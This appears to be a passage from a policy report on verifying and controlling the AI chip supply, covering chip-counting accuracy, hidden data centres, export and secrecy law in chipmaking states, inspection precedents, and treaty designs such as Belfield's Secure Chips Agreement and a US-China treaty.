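The 20.2 million figure also appears to be for the end of 2025. NVIDIA alone was expected to add about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the total has probably more than doubled, and 1% of it would now be more than 400,000.

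Public data is too imprecise to reveal a shortfall of that size. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The world total should be more accurate than the figures for individual chip models, because some errors cancel out, but not accurate to 1%. The factories' own records could be accurate enough. Recent growth has been so fast that two years of shipments make up a large majority of all chips shipped. Inspectors with two or three years of records from TSMC and the HBM makers could therefore work out fairly well how many chips to look for. Chipmaking states could also help with the search for hidden chips if their companies shared these records.

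### Chips already sold

Inspectors could learn from production records how many chips were made, but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million with no known owner, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The chips' locations are harder to establish than their owners, and Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house only about 15% of the total.

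Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024 alone.

Inspectors could find a large hidden data centre much more easily than a small one. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water chillers. Its computing hall needs only about 2,000 square metres, and very few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, so the site stands out in satellite images. An automated classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of those below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

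These results assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. A government that disguised the cooling and generated its own power could avoid detection more easily, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The worked example supports this, since 202,000 hidden H100s could do just as much training after the world's total had doubled. Old chips will eventually wear out, but AI hardware generally lasts for several years.

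### Remote access

Even a perfect custody record would not show who is using a chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. The record for the rented chips would name a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese ownership exclude those chips.

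Only the country that hosts the data centre, or the company that runs it, can check this. Ansari describes identity checks on cloud customers, modelled on those banks use. A single company can run these checks easily, but if a customer splits its work among several companies or countries, no one sees all of it.

Renting can also make oversight easier. Barnett wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. The draft treaty likewise lets non-members rent chips in member states, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. Remote access is mainly a problem for controls that end at the point of sale, such as export licences.

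### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, but point out that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.

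The range matters enormously for a compute threshold. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s today, and ask when a developer could reach it in the same time on 16, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. The number of chips has to fall by a factor of 6,250:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Until a tenth of the computing is enough | Until 16 H100s are enough |
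|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.1 years |

At the slow rate, a regime based on counting chips might last just long enough for secure metering inside chips to become widespread. At the fast rate, it would fail years earlier, however well TSMC and SK Hynix cooperated. Extrapolating either rate for that long is speculative, and no one has shown that 16 chips could be enough for the capabilities that worry these authors. But a government that relies on chip controls is betting on the slow rate.

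Falling hardware requirements for frontier AI would eventually weaken control of the factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to keep secret today. If fewer, simpler chips became sufficient, more existing fabs could make them and a secret fab would become feasible. They expect hidden data centres to escape inspection before that happens, because a data centre is smaller and easier to hide than a fab.

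Scher and colleagues would slow the decline by restricting research. Their draft covers research that makes training general-purpose AI much more efficient, as well as advances in AI chip design and fabrication. Read literally, it would put TSMC's development of its 1.4 nm process under international control, or forbid it. Chipmaking states would then have to accept limits on developing new processes as well as open their plants. This would also change how Taiwan's N-2 rule works, because a new process in Taiwan allows an older one to be used in Arizona.

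### Barnett's case for keeping the supply chain narrow

Barnett's advice is for governments that have not decided to restrain AI but may want to later. It relies on restraint being far easier before a model is trained than after. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while a few are enough to run the finished model, and no one can yet prove to a rival that every copy is gone. This advantage depends on governments still being able to find the large clusters that training needs, which is much more likely if new chips come from a few known factories.

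Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking a "governance asset" and wants states to protect it with export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, Barnett wants them to allow such equipment only into places that are likely to accept future inspections. Barnett thinks controlling equipment is considerably easier than tracing chips after their sale. A new manufacturing method that didn't need giant fabs could also end the concentration, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely to happen soon because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

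The argument for acting early is that a government can approve next year a sale it refuses today, but cannot easily recall a machine once it is sold. Barnett also argues that no one will recognise in advance the point at which chipmaking has spread too far. This reasoning is persuasive for etching and deposition tools but somewhat weaker for lithography, because ASML's machines need parts and servicing that the Dutch government could later withhold.

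China is the main difficulty. Refusing to sell it chipmaking machines has kept its output of AI chips down, but has also encouraged it to build a supply chain that foreign governments cannot inspect or cut off. The draft treaty, which Barnett co-wrote, makes China one of its two leading members. The plan therefore needs the consent of the country that Western governments most want to keep these machines from. Barnett's test of likely compliance doesn't resolve this problem, because no one knows whether China would accept inspectors five years from now, and years of refused licences may make it less willing.

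Barnett also describes the costs as relatively small but does not estimate them. Toolmakers such as ASML would lose sales in China, and buyers of AI chips would stay exposed to a war or blockade around Taiwan. If algorithms improve at close to the fastest estimated rate, governments would be accepting these losses and risks for an option that expires within a few years.

Barnett's minimum condition is easier to defend than a general policy of keeping chipmaking in as few places as possible. It concerns whether a country would accept inspectors, so it does not rule out new fabs in countries that would. TSMC's plants in Arizona and Rapidus's in Hokkaido could meet it, though inspectors would have a few more sites to visit. The condition supports Dutch and Japanese licensing of chipmaking machine exports, where officials already judge each buyer. It gives little support to Taiwan's lag rule,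 which holds back a plant in Arizona whether or not the United States would let inspectors in.

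## Where national secrecy and export law obstruct international inspection

Barnett's condition assumes that a chipmaking country can accept inspectors if it wants to, but this takes much more than the power to refuse an export. A ministry can stop a machine from leaving the country by withholding a licence. To admit international inspectors, a government also needs authority over a private company's plant, a lawful way to show protected technology to foreigners, and some legal relationship with the body that employs the inspectors.

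No court or ministry seems to have decided yet how the chipmaking states' laws apply to inspectors of AI chips. Most answers are inferences from the statutes' wording, and a court could read them differently.

### Inspectors as recipients of protected technology

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act requires a company to get approval, or at least file a report, before it exports national core technology to a "foreign corporation, etc." (CSET's translation). The Act doesn't define that phrase, but "etc." could cover an international agency, and the industry ministry already treats giving technical documents to a foreign government for certification as an export. By inference, a Samsung engineer who explained a process recipe to an international inspector would be exporting it, but letting the inspector count sealed boxes of wafers would transfer no technology.

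The same Act could allow inspections, because the minister can approve exports. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Industry Introduces Comprehensive and Rapid Export Review Procedures*, in July 2023 the ministry announced a simplified annual review for technology exports connected with the approval of medicines overseas. A similar annual approval could cover a standing team of inspectors, so that Samsung wouldn't need a new decision for each visit.

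A separate rule applies when Korean state bodies disclose information on core technology themselves. They may do so only if harm to security and the economy is unlikely, and they must consult the companies, get the minister's consent and refer the case to the technology protection committee. This procedure is workable for annual declarations but too slow for an urgent inspection. A treaty with its own inspection rules could probably replace it, because the Act gives way to other statutes and a properly ratified treaty has the force of domestic law under the Korean constitution.

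The newer espionage offence is a greater worry for employees. Since 13 September 2026, anyone who collects or passes on state secrets at the direction or inducement of a foreign country "or equivalent organization" has faced three to 30 years in prison. *Beyond North Korea, Seoul’s spy law targets tech theft* (Moon, 2026) notes that designation as core technology does not by itself make information a state secret. The law firm Yoon & Yang expects a broader reading in *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026). It thinks courts could count core technologies and even some important trade secrets as state secrets, and warns that prosecutors might mistake routine reports to a foreign head office for espionage.

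Employees who follow an inspection plan that their government has approved should be safe under either reading, but those who say more than the plan allows are at risk. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to interview fab workers, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments protect and pay insiders who report hidden facilities. Under the new offence's wording, a technician who told inspectors about an undeclared HBM line could be prosecuted if a court held that the line was a state secret and the inspection agency was an "equivalent organization".

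The offences Taiwan created in 2022 for leaking core-technology secrets (Taipei Times, *Penalties set for economic espionage*, 2022) leave the same gap. TSMC can authorise disclosure of its own secrets, so showing inspectors what the company has approved should not be a crime, but a whistleblower would have no such authorisation. A prosecutor might also argue that an international agency, though not a foreign state, is under foreign control if the United States and China govern it, as the draft treaty proposes. Taiwan and South Korea would therefore both need to create a legally protected channel for whistleblowers before inspectors could rely on them.

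### The 2021 American request for chip data

Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers have already had to decide how much to tell a foreign government. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent questions to chipmakers and their customers. It asked chipmakers about their process nodes, inventories, order backlogs, delivery times and expansion plans, and asked them to list each product's three largest customers and those customers' shares of sales. Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the government had other tools if companies did not cooperate.

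TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all replied by the November deadline but withheld details about individual customers. South Korea's government had already raised its companies' concerns with Washington. The US Commerce Department received more than 150 responses and reported in January 2022 that the median buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

The companies objected to giving a foreign government production data mainly on commercial grounds, and secrecy laws did not stop them from providing it. Competitors could use a list of customers and volumes to decide whom to approach, and buyers could use it to judge their own bargaining power. A chip registry needs the same information. Without customers' names, inspectors could estimate total output but could not follow a processor beyond the packaging plant.

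The companies' response to a voluntary request is only a rough guide to how they would respond to a treaty. They already give buyers' names to licensing officials when the law requires it. The request also came from a government that wanted to build up Intel and Micron, which compete with the companies it was questioning. An international agency might be less suspected of favoring competitors, but its staff would come from more countries.

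### Managed access and counting at the gate

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to reassure chemical companies about their trade secrets. They responded partly with managed access, a set of rules for "challenge" inspections, which one member state can demand at short notice at a site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed substances, and have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of visiting all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance another way.

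A fab could use most of these methods. It could switch off the screens that display process settings while inspectors counted the lithography machines. Wasil and colleagues suggest using the number of machines and the floor area to estimate a plant's maximum output. They also want inspectors to check sample chips, perhaps partway through production, for any monitoring features an agreement requires. Samples would need tight restrictions because a cross-section under an electron microscope reveals a good deal about how a fab made a chip. As in the chemical precedent, the test could report only whether the required feature is there.

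Managed access has had little testing in challenge inspections, where it matters most. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but states have never used the challenge procedure. The American law implementing the Convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. A chipmaking state could weaken a fab inspection treaty in the same way.

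The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more experience with secret industrial processes. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, are both a trade secret and a proliferation risk. In the early 1980s six countries worked out rules that let inspectors enter centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. Inspectors could look for signs of weapons-grade enrichment without studying the centrifuges. Two of the six, the Netherlands and Japan, are also among the states that control chipmaking equipment, and they have already accepted foreign inspectors around some of their most sensitive machinery.

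Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws a cautiously hopeful conclusion from such cases. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. The best nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, although they faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat. Weaker earlier systems missed secret facilities. Baker expects AI verification to become about as manageable as nuclear verification only if researchers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing data and software. The argument mainly concerns chips in data centres, whose owners want to protect what they are computing. The centrifuge plants are a closer comparison for fabs, because a fab's owner wants to protect the factory itself.

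Inspectors could avoid much of the problem by counting products as they leave the plant. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States kept up to 30 inspectors outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviet Union did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and did not need to enter the production halls. At Votkinsk the Americans used an X-ray scanner to distinguish banned missiles from a permitted type. But in March 1990 the Soviets sent out three missiles without a scan during a dispute over how the Americans would use the machine.

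AI chips are much harder to monitor at a factory gate than missiles. In the earlier worked example, a fab secretly diverted 12,000 large dies a month. At about 800 mm² each and the usual wafer thickness, they would total only about seven litres of silicon and weigh 17 kilograms. Inspectors would have to check people and parcels as well as lorries. Korean fabs already have some of the necessary controls, because Korean law requires holders of core technology to take measures such as searching belongings at the entrance.

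Gate counts need no process recipes, but they do expose yield. The fab in the example started 4,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, and its output went into 72,000 processors with two dies each:

yield = (72,000 × 2) / (4,000 × 60) = 60%

An inspector who knew the number of wafers and finished processors could work out the factory's yield, the share of chips that work, because die size is easy to measure. Competitors would value that figure highly. An agency could combine several products and report only once a quarter whether the totals balanced, but this would also make it easier to hide a diversion from one product. A better compromise would be to let a few inspectors see the detailed figures and have them tell member governments only whether they had found a discrepancy.

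Those inspectors would need a strong reason to keep companies' secrets. Under Korean law, officials who leak technology secrets face up to five years in prison, and a presidential decree could probably extend the duty of secrecy to foreign inspectors. But international inspectors usually have immunity from prosecution, so the threat would mean little unless the agency agreed in advance to waive immunity for anyone who leaked a company's secrets.

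### Monitoring as a condition of an export licence

The Netherlands and Japan could obtain access for inspectors by selling chipmaking machines only to fabs that accept monitoring. The United States has done this on a small scale. Its standing authorisations, which let Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants receive American equipment until the end of 2025, required the plants to accept on-site reviews by US officials. Wasil and colleagues describe a comparable American programme for arms exports, Blue Lantern, in which officials check buyers before a sale and after delivery.

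The legal difficulty is one of purpose. Dutch administrative law forbids officials to use a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. Under Article 15 of the EU's dual-use regulation, authorities deciding on a licence must take account of all relevant considerations, including:

- International obligations and commitments, including those under export control arrangements and ratified treaties.
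- Sanctions.
- National foreign and security policy.
- The intended end use and the risk of diversion.

The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer in May 2026 that national security is decisive in export control, and that its policy aims to prevent proliferation and unwanted end use. A condition meant to keep chips away from an army fits those aims more easily than one meant to stop any country, including an ally, from training a dangerous AI model. The government could argue that losing control of such a model would threaten Dutch security, but so far it has not based its chip controls on that risk.

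A treaty would change the position considerably. If the Netherlands joined an agreement on AI chips, helping to carry it out would fall under the first consideration on the list. A non-binding political agreement among supplier states might be enough, because that consideration covers "commitments" as well as obligations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an obvious example of such a commitment, is not legally binding.

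Japanese law is narrower. Article 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permits for goods whose export could undermine international peace and security. A separate paragraph lets the government require export approval to fulfil a treaty, if the Cabinet issues an order. Officials may attach conditions under Article 67, but only the minimum needed to ensure the licensed transaction goes ahead as approved.

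In the 1960s Japan's trade ministry refused to let exhibitors send certain goods to a trade fair in Beijing and Shanghai, in line with a Western embargo on communist countries. The Tokyo District Court held in 1969 that the refusal was unlawful because this law then allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons, although the court awarded no damages. Parliament did not add international security to the relevant provisions until 1987. A Japanese toolmaker could bring a similar case against a condition that served AI safety in general.

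The table applies these texts to three possible conditions. The classifications are inferences from the wording, not settled law.

| What the buyer must accept | Dutch licence | Japanese licence |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to check that the machine is where the licence says and serves the declared purpose | Allowed now | Allowed now, if no lighter condition would do |
| Records of every AI chip made with the machine and its first buyer | Arguable now on grounds of military use, clearer under an international commitment | Doubtful now, clearer under a treaty and a Cabinet order |
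| Sale of AI chips only to data centres under international monitoring | Needs an international commitment or a new legal ground | Needs a treaty and a Cabinet order, and probably an amendment |

Even a lawful condition would bind only the exporter, so ASML would have to write the monitoring terms into its sales contracts. If a fab later turned inspectors away, the Dutch government could deny it parts and new machines but could not order it to admit the inspectors. The condition would also not cover machines delivered before it took effect or fabs inside the EU, such as Intel's plant in Ireland, which needs no export licence for its EUV machines.

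Dutch policy is also country-neutral. A condition imposed only on Chinese buyers would contradict what the government tells parliament, so it would have to apply to TSMC, Samsung and Intel too. This would help oversight, because those three companies make nearly all the chips that an international regime would track. It is also a serious political obstacle, because the United States would probably object to a Dutch rule about who may inspect Intel.

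### Nuclear safeguards in Taiwan

An inspection treaty that left out TSMC would be nearly useless, but Taiwan cannot join most treaties because it is not a member of the United Nations and few governments recognise it as a state. For example, it is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the Convention's inspectors do not visit its plants, even though Taiwan has a large chemical industry and has said it is willing to comply.

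The IAEA inspects in Taiwan largely because a safeguards agreement was signed just before Taiwan lost its membership of the agency. The Republic of China, as Taiwan's government formally calls itself, was an original member and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The IAEA, Taiwan and the United States signed the safeguards agreement on 6 December. Three days later the agency's board recognised Beijing as China's only representative, which ended Taiwan's membership, but the agreement stayed in force.

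In practice the IAEA treats Taiwan much like a member state with safeguards. Its inspectors verify nuclear material there, and since 1998 Taiwan has also accepted the wider access that the agency introduced after missing Iraq's secret weapons programme. The IAEA reports its findings under the name "Taiwan, China" and describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. Beijing joined the agency in 1984 and has tolerated the arrangement.

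Nuclear inspections in Taiwan depended on outside pressure, much of it from the United States. Taiwan relied on American nuclear fuel and technology, so Washington could threaten to cut off its whole nuclear industry, and supply agreements made peaceful use a condition. Taiwan still pursued a nuclear weapons option in the 1970s and 1980s while under safeguards. It abandoned the effort for good only in 1988, when the deputy head of its nuclear research institute defected with documents and Washington made it close a research reactor.

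Much of this could carry over to fabs. TSMC depends on Dutch machines, American technology and Japanese materials at least as heavily as Taiwan's reactors depended on American fuel. A three-way agreement could again let a supplier state back Taiwan's promises, and the inspectorate could again avoid taking a position on Taiwan's sovereignty. Taiwan has domestic authority over TSMC, so it could pass a law giving inspectors access even though Taiwan had no seat in any international body.

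The timing cannot be repeated, because a new agreement would have no earlier membership to build on. Fisheries provide some evidence that a new agreement could still cover Taiwan. Taiwan takes part in the commission that manages tuna stocks in the western and central Pacific as a "fishing entity" called Chinese Taipei, and the commission's rules allow inspectors to board Taiwanese boats on the high seas. China is also a member, so Beijing has accepted a newer arrangement that binds Taiwan without calling it a state, though TSMC's fabs matter far more to Beijing than tuna does.

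China's role in the inspectorate would be a harder problem than what to call Taiwan. States under nuclear safeguards can reject individual inspectors, and a similar rule would let Taiwan keep mainland Chinese nationals out of TSMC's plants. Keeping TSMC's data from China would be harder, because the draft treaty proposes giving China one of the two initial seats on the governing council. Taiwan would need the agency's staff to hold the detailed records and give the council only their conclusions. China would then have to trust inspections of Taiwan's fabs that it could neither join nor check, while inspectors from other countries worked inside SMIC.

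## Four ways to join national limits into shared control

Whether China would accept inspectors in SMIC's fabs on those terms depends on what it would get in return. The chipmaking states could join their separate rules into one system in four main ways. States could coordinate their control lists, sell chips only to countries that accept safeguards, put chip production under a treaty led by the United States and China, or leave the smaller chipmaking countries to set conditions of their own. These approaches differ in who has to agree, how well they would survive if a chipmaking state left, and what they offer China.

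### Coordinated national lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries limited exports to communist states during the Cold War. A COCOM member could block another's sale, but Wassenaar members decide each licence application for themselves. They agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and write them into national law. If one member refuses to sell a sensitive item and another approves an essentially identical sale, the second must notify the rest but can go ahead. China and Taiwan are not members.

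Every change to the lists still needs consensus among members, so Russia can keep a new type of chipmaking machine off them indefinitely. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, like-minded members have worked in smaller groups. The United States reached its unpublished deal of January 2023 with just the Netherlands and Japan. In 2024 several governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, added similar new items, such as quantum computers, to their national lists. The United States then dropped some of its licence requirements for countries with matching controls. This looser group has no charter or secretariat.

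*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Wassenaar as one precedent for a system that could pause large AI training runs. The paper argues that such a system needs rules, enforcement and verification, and would fail if any one were missing. Wassenaar is a weak model by that standard. It supplies common rules but leaves enforcement to each member, and it does not require members to count the chips their fabs make or let anyone else count them.

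COCOM's history shows that a single lapse can do a lot of damage. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, after describing it falsely to licensing officials. Other governments learned of the sale only years later. The affair prompted Japan to change its export law in 1987.

The American-led Pax Silica group is newer and broader. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Taiwan has guest status. The Netherlands joined in June 2026. The founding declaration is non-binding, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), so the Dutch took on no legal duty to restrict exports.

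Some observers in India called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* is weaker than that description suggests. Its signatories say only that they "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", and they promise no common list, licence or inspection. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a second declaration, committing themselves to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). A cap on AI training would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

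On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan are not on the list of signatories in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The ten proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but left open how to carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

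A related American project may be more useful for tracking chips. In August the State Department invited bids of up to $50 million for a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, that would check cryptographic shipment records against customs declarations. A similar system could carry an AI chip's custody record across borders. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

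Singapore's experience shows that signing a declaration gives a country little protection from American law, which is still the binding part of the system. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Four days later, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts American-owned buyers that meet reporting requirements. Under the same rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties.

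Coordinated lists are the easiest design to start, because only the countries that make a given item have to agree, but they are also the easiest to leave. If Japan loosened its licensing, the Dutch could do little beyond objecting, and the United States would have to fall back on its claimed authority over foreign-made equipment.

The lists don't require China's consent and offer it nothing. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

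### Chips in return for safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT forbids members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards cover the material. Under Belfield's agreement, a new International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether countries follow them. Suppliers would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that pass, though a country that failed could qualify later.

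Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Suppliers give every advanced chip a unique ID and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. A chain of custody makes the latest recorded holder responsible for each chip, and auditors check random samples.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as ways to confirm where a chip is.
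4. Suppliers withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

Random audits work much better against large diversions than small ones. Suppose a company's register lists a million chips, of which 10,000 have disappeared, and auditors try to find 300 chips chosen at random. The chance that they miss the diversion is:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If only 1,000 chips have disappeared, the chance that auditors miss the loss rises to 74%, and they would need about 3,000 checks to reduce that chance to 5%. Belfield considers random audits sufficient because a frontier training run needs so many chips. But auditors can sample only registered chips, so they would not find working processors that a fab had written off as scrap.

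The location check in the third phase measures how long a chip takes to answer a cryptographic challenge from a trusted computer. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if diverting a chip from Europe to China added 8,000 kilometres each way, the reply would arrive about 80 milliseconds late. Belfield puts the delay at only a few microseconds, so the method is more practical than Belfield suggests, at least for detecting a move to another continent.

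Belfield argues for feasibility mainly by comparing AI chip suppliers with nuclear suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) coordinates exports of nuclear and related dual-use goods, and each of the dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. For example, only ASML makes EUV machines, and three companies make HBM.

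However, nuclear suppliers have had more trouble with politics than with numbers. They formed the NSG after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The group later required buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, but it exempted India in 2008 at the urging of the United States. China joined the NSG in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. In both cases a major supplier wanted to help a strategic partner and found a way around the rule. Members of a chip agreement would face the same temptation, along with strong commercial pressure from NVIDIA.

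Belfield considers the objections that withholding chips encourages smuggling, algorithms that need less computing, and home-grown chips. He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling is relatively small, and that a self-sufficient rival is years if not decades away. The first point is sound, but the other two look weaker now that Huawei makes about 1.5 million AI chips a year, though many of them still contain foreign HBM.

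Another objection is that the agreement would divide countries into haves and have-nots, as critics say the NPT does. Belfield accepts that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions, but notes that export controls already shape the world market and are likely to stay. Under the agreement, countries that cannot buy chips today would at least know how to qualify.

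Belfield responds similarly to the objection that the agreement would antagonise China, arguing that the 2024 controls cut China off from advanced chips entirely, while the agreement would let it regain access. This argument is somewhat weaker now that the United States has authorised H200 sales to China without the kind of AI safeguards Belfield has in mind. China would have to admit inspectors in return for access it can already partly get without them.

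The agreement would need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Leaving would hurt most of them because they depend on one another. If South Korea left to sell HBM freely, Samsung and SK Hynix would still need Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist. The United States is the exception. American companies design most AI chips and own most of the world's AI computing power, so the agreement would probably collapse if the United States left.

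Belfield expects the agency to start without China, which would make it much easier to set up but leave a large gap in its coverage. Two very large training runs could be hidden in 1% of the world's computing power, and Huawei's output for 2026 alone is more than four times that amount.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore begins with these two countries, which Belfield would keep apart, and then expands to as many others as possible.

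The treaty would require monitoring of chip production, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low. Of two models from 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues think the two powers could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and by imposing sanctions on those that refuse. This may well work for the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which all trade heavily with both powers. If one of them left the treaty, it would face pressure from its largest trading partners at the same time. The treaty's governing council could also admit countries with particular leverage over AI development. All the chipmaking states have such leverage, but the draft reserves no seat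 for them.

Taiwan has more reason to refuse, because it would be giving a government that claims its territory a say over its most important industry. China could slow TSMC's growth by withholding its vote on equipment sales. Taiwan would not have to accept this under any of the other designs. Without TSMC, the treaty would miss most of the chips it is meant to count.

China might accept the treaty because it would constrain the United States more. American companies own roughly 14 times as much AI computing power as China. A low limit on training would make much of that advantage useless for building new models, since a fairly small cluster can reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The American advantage in running existing models would remain. China would also get inspections of American data centres and an equal vote on the council.

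The same features make it hard to win support for the treaty in Washington. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, sensitive information might leak and industry would face costs. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative risks human extinction. A government that thinks that risk is much lower would probably not sign.

Recent summits have produced some cooperation on AI, but nothing close to shared control. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed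 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Xi used the Shenzhen meeting to call for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The new American chip rule took effect the same day.

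### Conditions set by the smaller chipmaking countries

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could also act without waiting for either great power. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that such "middle powers" cannot catch up in building frontier models and should instead exploit bottlenecks, which are things the leaders need and cannot easily make themselves. Dutch lithography and Taiwanese chipmaking are obvious examples. In return, middle powers would ask for computing power, access to the best models and protection against AI-enabled attacks. Leicht urges them to negotiate early because he expects the terms they can get to worsen as AI becomes more important. In an article on trusted coalitions, Liu also looks beyond the two superpowers.

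Leicht's plan is about access and security, not oversight. But the same countries could ask for monitoring instead, for example by supplying only fabs and chip designers that admit international inspectors. The table lists what each country could withhold, with rough timings.

| Country | What it could withhold | How soon buyers would notice | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines and their parts | Months for parts, longer for new machines | Needs American light sources |
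| Japan | Photoresist and coating machines | Months, as stocks run out | Relies on American protection |
| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM | Weeks to months | Relies on American protection and tools |
| Taiwan | Most advanced logic wafers and packaging | Weeks to months | Relies on American arms |

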